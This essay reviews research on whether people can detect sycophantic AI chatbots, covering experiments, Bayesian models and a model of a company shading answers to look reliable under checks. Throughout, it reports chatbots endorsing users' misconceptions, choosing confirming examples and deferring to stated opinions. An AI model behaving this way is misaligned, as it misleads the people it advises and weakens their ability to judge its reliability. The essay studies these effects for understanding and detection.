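High ratings show that people trusted a flatterer, which isn't quite the same as failing to spot one, because a user can see that an advisor is humoring her and still enjoy it. *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) asked people about bias directly. They discussed political topics with chatbots that either validated or challenged their views, and they judged the validating chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased. A user who judges bias by her own opinion will mostly find it in advisors who disagree with her and miss it in a flatterer who agrees.

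Naveed and Fain found a similar pattern with the four versions of GPT-5.4-mini they had tested on Reddit conflicts. They had 200 people discuss three policy questions, including a four-day workweek and a ban on single-use plastics, each with one of the versions. On a five-point scale, people rated the ordinary version 4.26 for trust and the accuracy-first version 3.73. They rated the most flattering version 4.47 for respect and the accuracy-first version 3.66. Ratings of the ordinary version didn't differ significantly from those of either flattering version on respect, satisfaction or trust.

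In a separate test, a simulated user kept pushing these versions toward wrong answers on factual questions. The accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6%, and the most flattering version 8.7%. The people discussing plastics never saw that test, and a policy debate gave them few chances to see the chatbot abandon a fact. The instructions also changed both the chatbot's warmth and its readiness to agree, so Naveed and Fain can't tell which of these qualities people were rating, and the accuracy-first version may just have seemed cold.

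The accuracy-first version also lowered people's confidence more often, in 13.9% of discussions compared with 3.6% for the ordinary version. Losing confidence could be a sign of good advice, but it is unpleasant, and a user who judges the conversation by how she feels afterward may count it as a fault.

In Naveed and Fain's second study, 198 people wrote two emails, one complaining about a wrong order and one about noisy neighbors, and revised them with feedback from one of the four versions. People who had the accuracy-first version added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the ordinary version. The final emails did not differ significantly in quality, as scored by an automatic grader. On a task this easy, flattery may have done too little harm for people to notice.

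### A comparison that nobody announced

Most of these participants had nothing to compare their chatbot with. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) gave each participant two chatbots. They recruited 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning and gave them two programs that didn't work well, one for predicting people's incomes and one for predicting wine quality, each with four planted errors. The students wrote down what they thought was wrong, then had 10 to 15 minutes to improve the program with a chatbot's help.

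Another AI model, hidden from the students, read each message and identified any misconceptions. One chatbot then endorsed those misconceptions, and the other corrected them. Each student used both chatbots, one for each program, without being told that they differed.

With the correcting chatbot, students closed an average of 49% of the gap between the program's original performance and its performance with all the errors fixed. With the flattering one they closed 5%, which was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement.

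Bo and colleagues then asked whether the students had noticed any difference between the chatbots. Twelve said no. Five mentioned something unrelated to flattery, such as formatting or the depth of explanations. Only seven described the flattery in some form, for instance by saying that one chatbot just validated their ideas. Ratings of helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment didn't differ significantly.

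The students noticed some differences. They gave the correcting chatbot higher marks for suggesting alternatives, and they thought their program had improved more with it. But several attributed the difference to themselves. One thought the flattering chatbot had done worse because of uninformed questions, and another thought it had offered no alternatives because nobody had asked it an open question. A third said that when you are "stuck in your head," you follow the same path and don't notice.

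Blaming the questions was a reasonable mistake. The two chatbots worked on different programs, so the students never saw them answer the same question. An opinion swap avoids this by keeping the question the same. The sample is also small, so seven out of 24 is only a rough guide to how often people notice flattery when they aren't looking for it.

Knowing about sycophancy didn't help much. Twelve students said in interviews they had seen everyday chatbots contradict themselves to keep agreeing. Only four of them were among the seven who recognized the flattery in the experiment.

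One student made the opposite mistake and distrusted the honest chatbot. The student believed that the income program couldn't be overfitting (memorizing its training examples instead of learning a general pattern) because it used only six kinds of information. The chatbot explained that the program was overfitting. The student ignored the correction and later rated the chatbot's reliability low because of it.

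### Examples that always fit

A chatbot can also flatter by choosing which examples to show, without praising anyone or offering an opinion. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other sequences. Someone who suspected "even numbers going up by two" would typically propose 8-10-12, and Wason would confirm that it fit. The rule was only that the numbers increase. People rarely found this out, because they kept proposing sequences that fit their own guess.

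Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths argue in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that a flattering chatbot does the same thing on the user's behalf, and that perfect reasoning won't protect her if she doesn't know it. Their imaginary user has seen some evidence, *d*₀, and gives each possible rule *h* a probability *p*(*h* | *d*₀). She states one rule, *h**, picked at random according to those probabilities. An honest chatbot ignores her guess and draws its next example, *d*, from the true rule. A flattering chatbot draws it from *h**. She takes the example for a fair sample and updates by Bayes' rule. Averaged over everything she might state and every example she might get, her new probability for a rule is

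$$\sum_{d}\frac{p(d\mid h)\,p(h\mid d_0)}{\sum_{h'}p(d\mid h')\,p(h'\mid d_0)}\;\sum_{h^*}p(d\mid h^*)\,p(h^*\mid d_0)=p(h\mid d_0).$$

The last sum is the chance that the flatterer shows her *d*. The sum in the denominator is the chance she gives to an honest source showing it. The two are equal, so they cancel, and on average her belief does not change.

Suppose she thinks two rules are equally likely. Rule A allows only consecutive even numbers, such as 8-10-12, and rule B allows any three even numbers. B is correct, and one in ten of its sequences is consecutive. If she states A, the flatterer shows her a consecutive sequence, which is ten times as likely under A as under B. This raises her confidence in A from 50% to 91%. If she states A again, a second example raises it to 99%. If she states B instead, the flatterer draws from B, and nine times in ten the sequence is not consecutive,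 which eliminates A. Averaged over the two rules she might state, her confidence in A after one example is still 50%. An honest chatbot would have drawn from B whichever rule she stated, and the average would have fallen to 9%.

So a population of such users makes no progress as a whole, while many individuals become nearly certain of something false. These users don't know how the chatbot picks what it shows them, unlike the informed user in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, who was rarely misled.

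Batista and Griffiths then tried this on 557 people, using a version of Wason's puzzle in which the rule was that all three numbers must be even. There were three rounds. In each one, people saw a sequence, guessed the rule, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Everyone saw 2-4-6 first, and GPT-5.1 supplied the other two sequences. Batista and Griffiths varied how it chose them:

| How the chatbot chose its sequences | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
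|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| However it liked, with no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as the one told to confirm people's guesses. The harm came from the choice of examples, and praise doesn't seem to have been the cause. A fifth group had a chatbot with instructions to make them feel intelligent and correct, but none about which sequences to show, and 11.8% of them found the rule. In the group whose chatbot confirmed their guesses, every sequence obeyed the true rule, so that chatbot was a factual flatterer tested on real people.

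Contradicting people's guesses helped less than showing them random sequences. A sequence like 2-8-14 refutes "goes up by two" but still suggests equal steps, whereas a random one is more likely to refute several wrong guesses at once. The random group's large drop in confidence is a little less certain than it looks, because 16% of that group never gave a final rating, compared with 2% of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. Even so, the contrast explains why people don't notice this kind of flattery. People who saw sequences that fit their guess had none of the repeated surprises that let the random group see something was wrong with theirs.

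They could have found out by stating a very different rule in the second round and checking whether the next sequence fit that too. But they saw only two new sequences and had no reason to use one to test the chatbot. People may not even realize that they have given it a cue. Batista and Griffiths cite Leung and Urminsky's research on web searches. Someone who worries about coffee will search for "caffeine health risks" rather than "caffeine health effects", get a page of risks, and not realize that the search terms slanted the results.

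### People who say they noticed

Many users notice when chatbots flatter them, and some explain how they can tell. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, all from the second half of 2025.

Many people pointed to stock praise, such as replies that open with "Perfect" or "Beautiful". This is the easiest sign to see but probably the least useful, because a polite, honest chatbot may also open with a compliment. The correcting chatbot in Bo and colleagues' experiment sometimes did. One user had learned to skip the compliments, which removes the verbal sycophancy but not any bias in the substance of the reply.

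Other users tested ChatGPT on things they already knew. One startup founder gave it deliberately flawed business ideas, and it supported them all. Another person pretended to be someone else to see what it would say. Some noticed that its answers on subjects such as car repairs and dental care reversed when they asked differently. These users had arrived at rough versions of the nurse's dosage test and the opinion swap without any theory. Others went outside the conversation and compared ChatGPT's answers with those of rival chatbots, search engines or books.

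These posts show that ordinary people can detect flattery, but not how many people miss it. Noshin and colleagues found them by searching for 73 terms, including "flattery" and "sycophantic", and a user who hasn't noticed flattery has no reason to write about it. If 50 people on a forum noticed flattery and posted about it, the search would find the same 50 posts whether chatbots had flattered 100 of the forum's members or 100,000. The detection rate would be 50% in the first case and 0.05% in the second.

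The number of posts is weak evidence of how often users notice flattery. The forum has 11.2 million members, and the sample contains about 54,000 users, or half a percent. The rest may have missed the flattery, noticed it but not posted about it, or never encountered any. Noshin and colleagues point out that Reddit's users are younger and more technically minded than most people, which probably makes them better than average at spotting flattery.

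Nobody checked whether the posters were right, either. A chatbot that gives two different answers about a car may be careless rather than flattering, and one that praises an idea may be responding to a good idea. Without that check, a user who sees flattery everywhere would look very perceptive in this sample.

Some posters learned about the flattery from other people. One was sure that a project would succeed because ChatGPT was so encouraging, but lost that confidence and gave up the project after many other users recognized that the chatbot was built to please. Suspicion doesn't always have such a strong effect, as the case of Allan Brooks shows.

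### Lies and compliments between people

People aren't much better at catching each other's lies. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined studies in which more than 24,000 people tried to tell lies from truths as they heard them, without training or special equipment. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

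A listener's feeling that someone is lying is very weak evidence of a lie. Listeners had this feeling about 47% of the lies they heard and 39% of the truths, a likelihood ratio of 1.2. If a lie and a truth are equally likely to begin with, the feeling raises the probability of a lie from 50% to 55%. A user who relies on her sense that a reply sounds insincere may do even worse with a chatbot, because it has no face or voice to reveal insincerity, and because a flatterer can mislead her without saying anything false.

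Park and colleagues (2002), in *How People Really Detect Lies*, asked roughly 200 people to recall a time when they had found out that someone had lied to them. Most had heard the truth from a third party or come across physical evidence, often days or more after the lie. Few had relied on how the liar looked or sounded at the time. These memories have the same gap as the Reddit posts, since people can't recall a lie they never discovered, but they suggest that when people do detect lies, the evidence mostly comes from outside the conversation.

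Flattery also has an advantage over ordinary lies because its target would like it to be true. In *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery* (2002), the psychologist Roos Vonk found that people who were flattered thought better of the flatterer, and were less skeptical of him, than people who only watched. Vonk attributes this to vanity, since praise agrees with what most people already think of themselves and so gives them little reason to look for a hidden motive.

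A conversation with a chatbot normally has no onlooker. The Reddit user who pretended to be somebody else may have found a partial substitute, because praise for an invented person is easier to judge objectively. A user who presented her own work as a stranger's could judge the praise with similar detachment, and doing so would also remove whatever prompts the chatbot to flatter her.

### Reasons not to look

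Some users notice the agreement and prefer it. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people discuss a personal situation with three chatbots in turn. One affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral, and one challenged them. No labels revealed the chatbots' styles, and each conversation lasted three exchanges. When asked which chatbot they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the affirming one, well above the third expected by chance.

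People who chose the flatterer were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, which have little to do with accuracy. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. So at least some participants could tell which chatbot was more objective when they had several to compare, but most participants chose a different one.

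In a longer experiment by the same team, people talked to one chatbot 12 times over three weeks. They discussed questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. At the end, their ratings of how much the chatbot had validated and challenged them broadly matched its instructions. People with the flattering chatbot could tell that it agreed with them a lot, but this didn't put them off. They felt more understood than people with the neutral chatbot from the start, and the feeling grew over the three weeks.

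Users can notice that a chatbot agrees with them without noticing what it leaves out. In another of the team's experiments, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either the flattering or the neutral chatbot. They rated the flattering one higher for emotional support and for building up their confidence. They rated the two about equally for practical advice and new perspectives, although the neutral chatbot had instructions to offer several perspectives and the flattering one to support the user's own.

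Many of the Reddit users in Noshin and colleagues' sample also wanted affirmation. By a rough count of emotional words, positive feelings about sycophancy or similar behavior appeared in about 10% of the discussions, and serious concerns in about 9.5%. Some people who were isolated or recovering from trauma said ChatGPT's validation really helped them, and one mental health practitioner defended it. Someone in that position has a reason not to test the chatbot, because she would lose the comfort if she found that it says the same things to everyone.

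A user can miss flattery when she wants both comfort and a judgment from the same reply. Suppose she asks whether she treated her sister badly, hoping the answer is no. The hope that makes her ask also discourages her from checking the answer. If she wants only comfort and knows she is getting it, she hasn't missed anything.

### Discounting without detecting

Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict whether, in an experiment, flattery would push users further toward what they already thought. It did not, although 82.3% of the researchers expected it to. Flattery ought to have this effect if users seldom notice it and often enjoy it.

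In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. Then they either decided on their own, talked to an ordinary chatbot, or talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic. The researchers measured the gap between the final choices of people who had started out leaning opposite ways. The ordinary chatbot made far more points for the user's leaning than against it, yet it narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations. It also made people slightly more accurate on questions with a correct answer.

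The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap less, though it didn't significantly widen it compared with no chat. People also found it less useful and enjoyable. They may have sensed that it was more sycophantic than they were used to, even if they couldn't have said what was wrong.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect chatbots to flatter and allow for it. Suppose that chatbots usually add two points to an honest score out of ten. A user who subtracts two from every score will be right on average, without detecting flattery in any particular reply. If she meets a chatbot that adds four, she will still subtract two, and her estimate will be two points too high. This would explain why people coped with ordinary flattery but were partly misled by the extra flattery.

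Other explanations are possible. The gap narrowed more when the chatbot stated more facts, or when it mentioned a number close to the correct answer. A lopsided reply can still tell the user something she didn't know, and she can benefit from that even if she discounts none of it. An average over 30 decisions can also hide cases where the advice did harm, although Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral decisions and others.

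The result is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' findings on quarrels. They compared a chatbot that sided with the user with one that sided against her, but had no group without a chatbot, so their figures don't show whether flattery left people more self-righteous than no advice would have. The topics also differ, since deciding how much money to give a stranger is a moral choice but doesn't require anyone to admit that she behaved badly.

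Some evidence suggests that people learn with practice to discount what chatbots tell them. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the gap narrowed more among people who used AI tools at least once a week. Bo and colleagues found that flattery did less damage to the beliefs of students who used chatbots heavily, although those students were no more likely to notice it. This would fit a habit of discounting whatever a chatbot says, but 24 students are too few to confirm it. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery swayed people's views of their own conflicts even after accounting for how familiar they were with AI. Someone who acts on a chatbot's bad stock forecast will eventually find out that it was wrong and can trust the next one less, but someone who asks about a quarrel may never learn how much she should have discounted the answer.

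## First point of dispute: telling flattery from honest agreement

A user has to know how often an honest advisor would agree with her before she can judge how much to discount her own advisor's agreement. If she is usually right, a good advisor will usually tell her so. It should also give her opinion some weight, because she may know things that it doesn't. Her ability to detect flattery depends partly on whether she can tell, from the conversation alone, how much agreement these two reasons justify.

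### How many agreements are too many?

Suppose again that an honest advisor is right 80% of the time, whatever the user says, and that a flatterer always agrees with her. If she is right a fraction *u* of the time, the honest advisor agrees with her with probability

$$0.8u+0.2(1-u).$$

Each agreement multiplies the odds of flattery by one divided by this number. If she starts from even odds, ten agreements on ten separate questions give very different results depending on what she thinks of herself:

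| How often she thinks she is right | How often she expects an honest advisor to agree | Odds of flattery after ten agreements |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1,024 to 1 |
| 70% | 62% | 119 to 1 |
| 90% | 74% | 20 to 1 |
| 100% | 80% | 9 to 1 |

Even a user who thinks she is never wrong should become suspicious of an advisor who keeps agreeing with her, since an honest advisor would make mistakes and so disagree with her a fifth of the time. But her suspicion also depends on how accurate she thinks honest advisors are. If she thinks she is right 90% of the time and honest advisors are right 95% of the time, ten agreements favor flattery by less than 5 to 1.

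Now suppose she thinks she is right 90% of the time but is right only half the time. She needs 16 agreements before the odds of flattery pass 100 to 1, while a user who knows she is right only half the time needs seven. So the overconfident user, who has the most to gain from an honest advisor, is the slowest to suspect a flatterer.

She will also misjudge an honest advisor. It will typically agree with her on five questions out of ten, but she expects seven or eight. If she wonders whether it is just guessing, she will take five agreements as 3.7-to-1 evidence that it is. An underconfident user makes the opposite mistake. If she is right 90% of the time but thinks she does no better than chance, she will treat ten agreements as 1,000-to-1 evidence of flattery when they are only 20-to-1.

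An opinion swap avoids this problem because its odds don't depend on how often she is right. But those odds assume that an honest advisor ignores her opinion, when sometimes it should take her opinion into account.

### When an honest advisor should follow the user

A patient suspects that a new soap caused her rash. Suppose patients are three times as likely to blame a soap when it caused the rash as when it didn't, and three times as likely to rule it out when it didn't cause the rash as when it did. A doctor who started at 50% should become 75% sure that the soap caused her rash. If she had ruled out the soap, he should have become 75% sure that it didn't.

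His verdict would follow her opinion both times, but he wouldn't be flattering her. In an opinion swap, at least one of her two statements is insincere, and it will mislead an honest advisor who takes her at her word. If the look of the rash had already made the doctor 80% sure that the soap caused it, her denial would have lowered his confidence only to 57%, and his verdict would have stayed the same. Honest advisors are therefore most likely to look like flatterers on open questions, which are also where chatbots follow users most.

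So she has to consider how far the answer moved, as well as whether it moved. In this example, her opinion should multiply or divide the doctor's odds by three. A doctor who went from 50% to 90% has multiplied them by nine, which is too much. But she can only recognize this if she knows that the right factor is three, and an overconfident user will overestimate that factor.

### The same opinion from somebody else

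Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) found a way around this in *BASIL*. They asked language models for the probability of an outcome under three conditions. The prompt either gave no opinion, said that a third person with a common first name believed the outcome would happen, or replaced that name with "I". If the user and the third person are equally well informed, an honest model should give their opinions equal weight, so a larger shift toward the user's opinion is a response to who holds it.

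They measured this extra movement in log odds:

$$\ln\frac{P_{\text{user}}}{1-P_{\text{user}}}-\ln\frac{P_{\text{third person}}}{1-P_{\text{third person}}}.$$

The measure doesn't require a correct answer, so it works for moral questions as well as factual ones. Atwell and colleagues used it on three tasks: predicting how an unfinished conversation would end, judging whether an action was moral, and judging whether behavior would be socially acceptable in a given country.

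All six models scored this way moved significantly further for the user than for the third person, but the amounts varied widely. When asked directly for a percentage, the smallest Llama 3.2 model moved an extra 1.163 in log-odds, enough to take an estimate from 50% to 76%. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved an extra 0.069, enough to take it to just under 52%. These are small or older models, so the figures are a poor guide to how much the leading chatbots of late 2026 flatter.

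GPT-4o mini moved 0.398 toward an opinion when the user held it and 0.323 when a third person did, so only 0.075 of the shift was specific to the user. A simple before-and-after test would have counted the whole shift, more than five times as much, as sycophancy.

The comparison can underestimate or overestimate flattery. As Atwell and colleagues acknowledge, a prompt that reports only one person's opinion may hint that the user shares it. The answer about the third person may then already contain some flattery, which the subtraction will remove from the estimate. The comparison can also count justified deference as flattery, because a user may know more than the third person. The patient knows when she changed her soap, so a doctor is right to give her opinion more weight than a stranger's.

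A second measure in *BASIL* checks whether a model's probabilities fit together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model puts the chance of a sale at 40%. It also says that the seller would be in a hurry in 60% of cases that end in a sale and 30% of those that don't. If it then learns that the seller is in a hurry, Bayes' rule tells it to believe in the sale with probability

$$\frac{0.6\times0.4}{0.6\times0.4+0.3\times0.6}\approx57\%.$$

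If the model estimates 65%, it has overreacted to the news by its own standards. If it raises its estimate to 80% after the user adds that she expects a sale, flattery has made the error worse. But if the model had underreacted and estimated 45%, flattery might have moved it to 57% and corrected its mistake.

In the experiments, moving toward the user's opinion sometimes increased GPT-4o mini's error and sometimes reduced it. Its typical error rose by about 10 percentage points in cases where it had overreacted before moving, and fell by about 10 where it had underreacted. Over all cases, the two effects nearly canceled out. A user therefore can't detect flattery by checking whether an advisor's answers make more or less sense after she gives her opinion.

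Atwell and colleagues also trained the smallest Llama model to give more coherent probabilities. One method reduced how much more the model moved for the user than for a third person from 1.163 to 0.120. But its response to the third person's opinion rose from about zero to 0.657, so the gap narrowed partly because the third person could now sway the model too.

### What a lone user could copy

To make the three-way comparison, the user asks for a percentage in each of three fresh chats. Suppose an advisor puts the chance that a café will succeed at 60% when she gives no opinion, 65% when she says her sister expects it to succeed, and 75% when she says she expects it to succeed herself. The odds are 1.5, about 1.9 and 3. Her sister's opinion multiplies the odds by about 1.2, while her own doubles them. If she and her sister know the same amount about cafés, her own opinion should count for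 no more than her sister's.

The patient no longer has to know how reliable she is, only whether her sister is about as well informed, which is often easier to judge. She can also reduce the effect of private knowledge by putting the same facts in every chat. If she always tells the doctor when she changed her soap and when the rash appeared, her opinion gives him little new information, so an honest answer should barely change when she adds it.

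A single comparison will reveal only a large shift. Nobody would notice Claude Haiku's shift of less than two percentage points without averaging over many questions. As with an opinion swap, the user should also compare the reasons in the replies.

### Using her own judgment as a yardstick

Suppose the user wants to know how accurate her advisor is, as well as whether it is biased in her favor. She may compare its answers with her own judgment and trust it more when the two agree. In *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024) worked out the consequences of doing this if she never learns the truth.

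In their model, a person follows a long series of issues in the news, such as how well masks prevent disease or how much fraud there was in an election. On each issue, she reasons for herself and sees a report from a source. She knows her reasoning is unreliable but assumes it has no political slant, so she judges the source against it. Psychologists have found that people do tend to overlook or underestimate their own biases.

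The model defines accuracy as a correlation with the truth, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect accuracy. Bias is a correlation with one side's political position, over and above any connection between that position and the truth. If the person has accuracy *a* and bias *b*, and the source has accuracy *α* and bias *β*, her reasoning and its reports have a correlation of

$$a\alpha+b\beta.$$

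The first term comes from both of them tracking the truth, and the second from a shared slant. Because she thinks that *b* is zero, she attributes all of the agreement to the truth. She divides by her own accuracy and concludes that the source's accuracy is

$$\alpha+\frac{b\beta}{a}.$$

Suppose a user's accuracy is 0.2 and her bias is 0.1. A partisan source on her side has an accuracy of 0.2 and a bias of 0.8, and a neutral source has an accuracy of 0.5 and no bias. Her reasoning correlates at 0.12 with the partisan source and 0.10 with the neutral one. She divides both correlations by her own accuracy, estimates the sources' accuracies at 0.6 and 0.5, and trusts the partisan source more, although the neutral one is much more accurate. If her own accuracy had been 0.8, with the same bias, she would have estimated the partisan source's accuracy at 0.3 and the neutral one's at 0.5.

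A small bias matters so much because her own judgment is poor. Even a perfect source would have a correlation of only 0.2 with her reasoning, so she has to treat slight differences in agreement as signs of large differences in accuracy. A slight bias that she shares with a source is then enough to mislead her. Gentzkow and colleagues show that the main results still hold if she assumes she is biased, as long as the bias she assumes is small enough.

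If her reasoning were noisy but unbiased, her trust in each source would eventually settle at the right level. With an accuracy of 0.2, she could tell a perfect source from a useless one after about 100 questions. This supports the view that a novice can learn whom to trust, because she wouldn't need to be an expert.

But in the model, the source doesn't copy her, and a flatterer does. It repeats her random mistakes as well as her biased ones, so it can mislead her even if she has no bias. Suppose a partial flatterer's answers correlate at 0.6 with her opinions. If she thinks this is only because both track the truth, she has to conclude that her accuracy multiplied by its accuracy equals 0.6. Neither can be more than 1, so both must be at least 0.6. If her real accuracy is 0.2, she will overestimate it at least threefold. If the flatterer repeats her opinions exactly, she has to conclude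 that both of them are perfectly accurate.

Gentzkow and colleagues found a similar effect without any copying. When people in the model are unsure of their own accuracy, biased people can become overconfident, and nobody becomes underconfident. Agreement doesn't show how much is due to their own accuracy and how much to the advisor's, since a correlation of 0.12 fits accuracies of 0.2 and 0.6 as well as 0.3 and 0.4. A user who becomes more confident will also expect more agreement from honest advisors, so the flatterer's continued agreement will seem less suspicious than before.

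The user could refuse to trust her own judgment, but then she would learn nothing about the advisor's accuracy. Gentzkow and colleagues prove that without some standard she takes to be unbiased, she can never rule out that a source is perfectly accurate, that it is unrelated to the truth, or that it is always wrong.

### Outcomes and expectations

Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, used simulations to compare ways of judging a source. One way is to compare its reports with what later turns out to be true, as a company does when it tries a new pregnancy test on many women and records which of them were pregnant. Another is to compare its reports with what the user already believes, so that she trusts the source more when it tells her something she thought likely and less when she thought it unlikely.

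People seem to use the second method. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* reports experiments in which participants rated a source as more reliable after it made a claim they expected. In one experiment they also lowered their ratings after an unexpected claim, but the evidence for this was inconclusive in another.

A flatterer does well under this method. Suppose a user is 70% sure of something and initially expects her advisor to be right two thirds of the time. If the advisor agrees with her three times, then under the rule in the simulations she becomes 97% sure and expects the advisor to be right 80% of the time. She would reach the same figures if she were wrong. If she had kept her trust fixed at two thirds, she would have become 95% sure, so adjusting her trust left her slightly more exposed to the flatterer.

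Part of the problem is that the rule treats each repetition as new evidence, which is why Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) call these simulated users "naïve" Bayesians in *Formal models of source reliability*. A rule that considered all the reports together would handle repetition correctly, but they argue that its conclusions would still depend on how much the user initially trusted the source.

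In the 2018 simulations, each user received ten reports about a single claim, and the researchers ran every combination of settings 1,000 times. The source's real reliability ranged from always wrong to always right. Users who adjusted their trust based on their expectations did about as well as users who never adjusted it. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) reports that the users who adjusted their trust did slightly worse when the source was reliable.

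Hahn and colleagues also found conditions in which no strategy helps. In the simulations, sources that were usually wrong defeated both kinds of user. Merdes and colleagues explain that once a user starts with even mild trust, consistent falsehoods look the same to her as consistent truths. If she starts out thinking the source is as likely to be wrong as right, its reports can't change her beliefs.

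The simulated users estimated the source's reliability somewhat better when they knew how often claims of that kind were true, especially if nearly all or nearly none were. But in those extreme cases they were already so sure of the answer that they almost ignored the source's reports. Similarly, the nurse who tests her advisor on familiar dosages can better judge its reliability, but she has little need for its answers on those dosages.

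Judging sources by how well their claims fit one's expectations can also lead people to opposite conclusions. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, simulated groups in which everyone started undecided about the same claim. In some groups, at least one member ended up more than 99.9% sure that the claim was true and another more than 99.9% sure that it was false. When the members didn't communicate, this happened only if they judged their sources by expectations. All of them aimed only at accuracy and had no feelings that could bias them, so chance differences in their early evidence were enough to make them disagree.

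Judging by outcomes avoids this circle, but the user has to be able to observe the outcomes, and she usually needs many of them. She can't rerun a quarrel to see who was to blame. Even when an outcome is clear, she has to trust something to know it. Von Sydow and colleagues point out that nobody observes a pregnancy directly, only a growing belly and later a baby. They still think the distinction is useful in practice, since a birth settles the matter by any ordinary standard.

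### What each side can claim

Suppose an advisor puts the chance that the café will succeed at 40% when the user gives no opinion, 42% when she says her sister is hopeful, and 70% when she says she is hopeful herself. Comparing these answers gives her good evidence of flattery, even if she doesn't know whether the café will succeed or how good her own judgment is. People who say that flattery is detectable are right about this kind of case. She should also give more weight to the 40% than to the 70%, since the advisor gave that estimate before she said she was hopeful.

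A second advisor says 70% in all three chats. It shows no tilt, but it may still be wrong. Perhaps it learned about cafés from cheerful magazine profiles of the ones that survived, and she has read the same profiles. It would pass every test that changes only her stated opinion, and its answer would agree with her own judgment. People who say that a user can't know whether to trust her advisor are right about this case. More questions of the same kind won't help, because her judgment has the same fault as the advisor's.

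## Second point of dispute: an advisor that expects to be tested

An opinion swap works well on an advisor that isn't prepared for one. Plutarch worried more about flatterers who are prepared for such tests. Those who hang around the kitchen at dinnertime are easy to spot, so he warns against the man "who does not seem to flatter". This man is usually sober, always busy, and solemn. He knows that people take frankness as a sign of friendship, so he imitates it, much as a cook adds something bitter to a dish that would otherwise be too sweet.

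Plutarch says the flatterer is frank only about small things. If someone shows him a bad piece of writing, he complains that the paper is rough. He scolds a man about his haircut but keeps quiet when the man neglects his children or squanders his money. King Ptolemy's flatterers would argue with him until midnight about an obscure word or a line of verse, but none of them objected to his cruelty.

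A user who counts criticisms would mistake this kind of advisor for an honest one. Suppose a chatbot reviews her plan for a café and finds ten faults, all in the menu and the decor, when the real problem is that the rent is more than the café can earn. If she notices that none of the ten would change her decision, she could suspect that the chatbot is still flattering her. But an honest advisor would also find only small faults in a good plan, so she can't tell flattery from an honest review unless she already knows that the rent is too high.

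Some flatterers disguise their praise by asking for advice or corrections. Plutarch recommends giving them absurd advice and senseless corrections to see whether they accept them. The test works only if the flatterer doesn't recognize it. One who does will object loudly and gain a reputation for frankness.

### A company that wants its model to look reliable

Cheng and Reshidi work out how a chatbot would answer if a company designed its answers around the way users check them. In their model, the company advertises how reliable its chatbot is, for example by publishing its score on math problems. A user with a tax question doesn't know whether the chatbot is equally reliable on taxes. The company knows it isn't but wants her to believe it is. The company doesn't benefit directly from agreeing with her, and it isn't directly penalized when she checks an answer.

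The company can't consider each question as it arrives, so during training it fixes a policy, which is a rule for turning the chatbot's best estimate into the answer it gives. The user knows the policy, but she doesn't know whether a particular answer came from a model as reliable as advertised, which would report its estimate honestly, or from a less reliable one following the policy.

A model should start from what the user already knows and move away from it as far as its evidence justifies. A more reliable model has better evidence, so its answers usually differ more from what the user expected. The user can therefore identify a less reliable model that reports honestly, because its answers stay too close to what she expected.

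The company can lose credibility in three ways. Its answers may be spread out differently from those of the advertised model. A check may expose its lower accuracy, since even its honest answers tend to be further from the truth. A check may also expose distortion, since answers that the policy moves away from the chatbot's own estimate tend to be even further from the truth. The third loss grows with the square of the distortion.

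Cheng and Reshidi prove that honest reporting is never the company's best policy, no matter how users check. A tenth of the distortion brings roughly a tenth of the benefit but only a hundredth of the loss, so a small enough distortion nearly always leaves the company better off. Honesty could be best only if checking exactly canceled the benefit at every possible answer. That can't happen because very surprising answers are so much more typical of the advertised model that, at some point, the company gains more from giving them more often than it loses from a check.

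If every answer is equally likely to be checked, the company does best by exaggerating. In one of Cheng and Reshidi's numerical examples, the advertised model would give 97% of the weight to its evidence and 3% to the user's expectation, while the real one gives 30% to its evidence and 70% to the expectation. Suppose a user expects a diet to take off two kilograms, and the chatbot's best estimate is four. By their formula, more checking reduces the exaggeration but never removes it. The best answer for the company is 5.6 kilograms if nobody checks, 4.4 if users check a quarter of all answers, and 4.1 if they check every one.

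Flattery appears when the user checks surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones. Each check hurts the less reliable chatbot on average, and she checks answers close to her view less often, so the company has a reason to move answers toward her view. In the same example, suppose the chance of a check rises from zero for a fully expected answer toward a quarter as answers become more surprising. The company's best policy is then to shade about 85% of the chatbot's estimates toward her view and exaggerate only the most surprising ones. The flattery spreads as the advertised reliability rises, and it fades when the chatbot is nearly as reliable as advertised.

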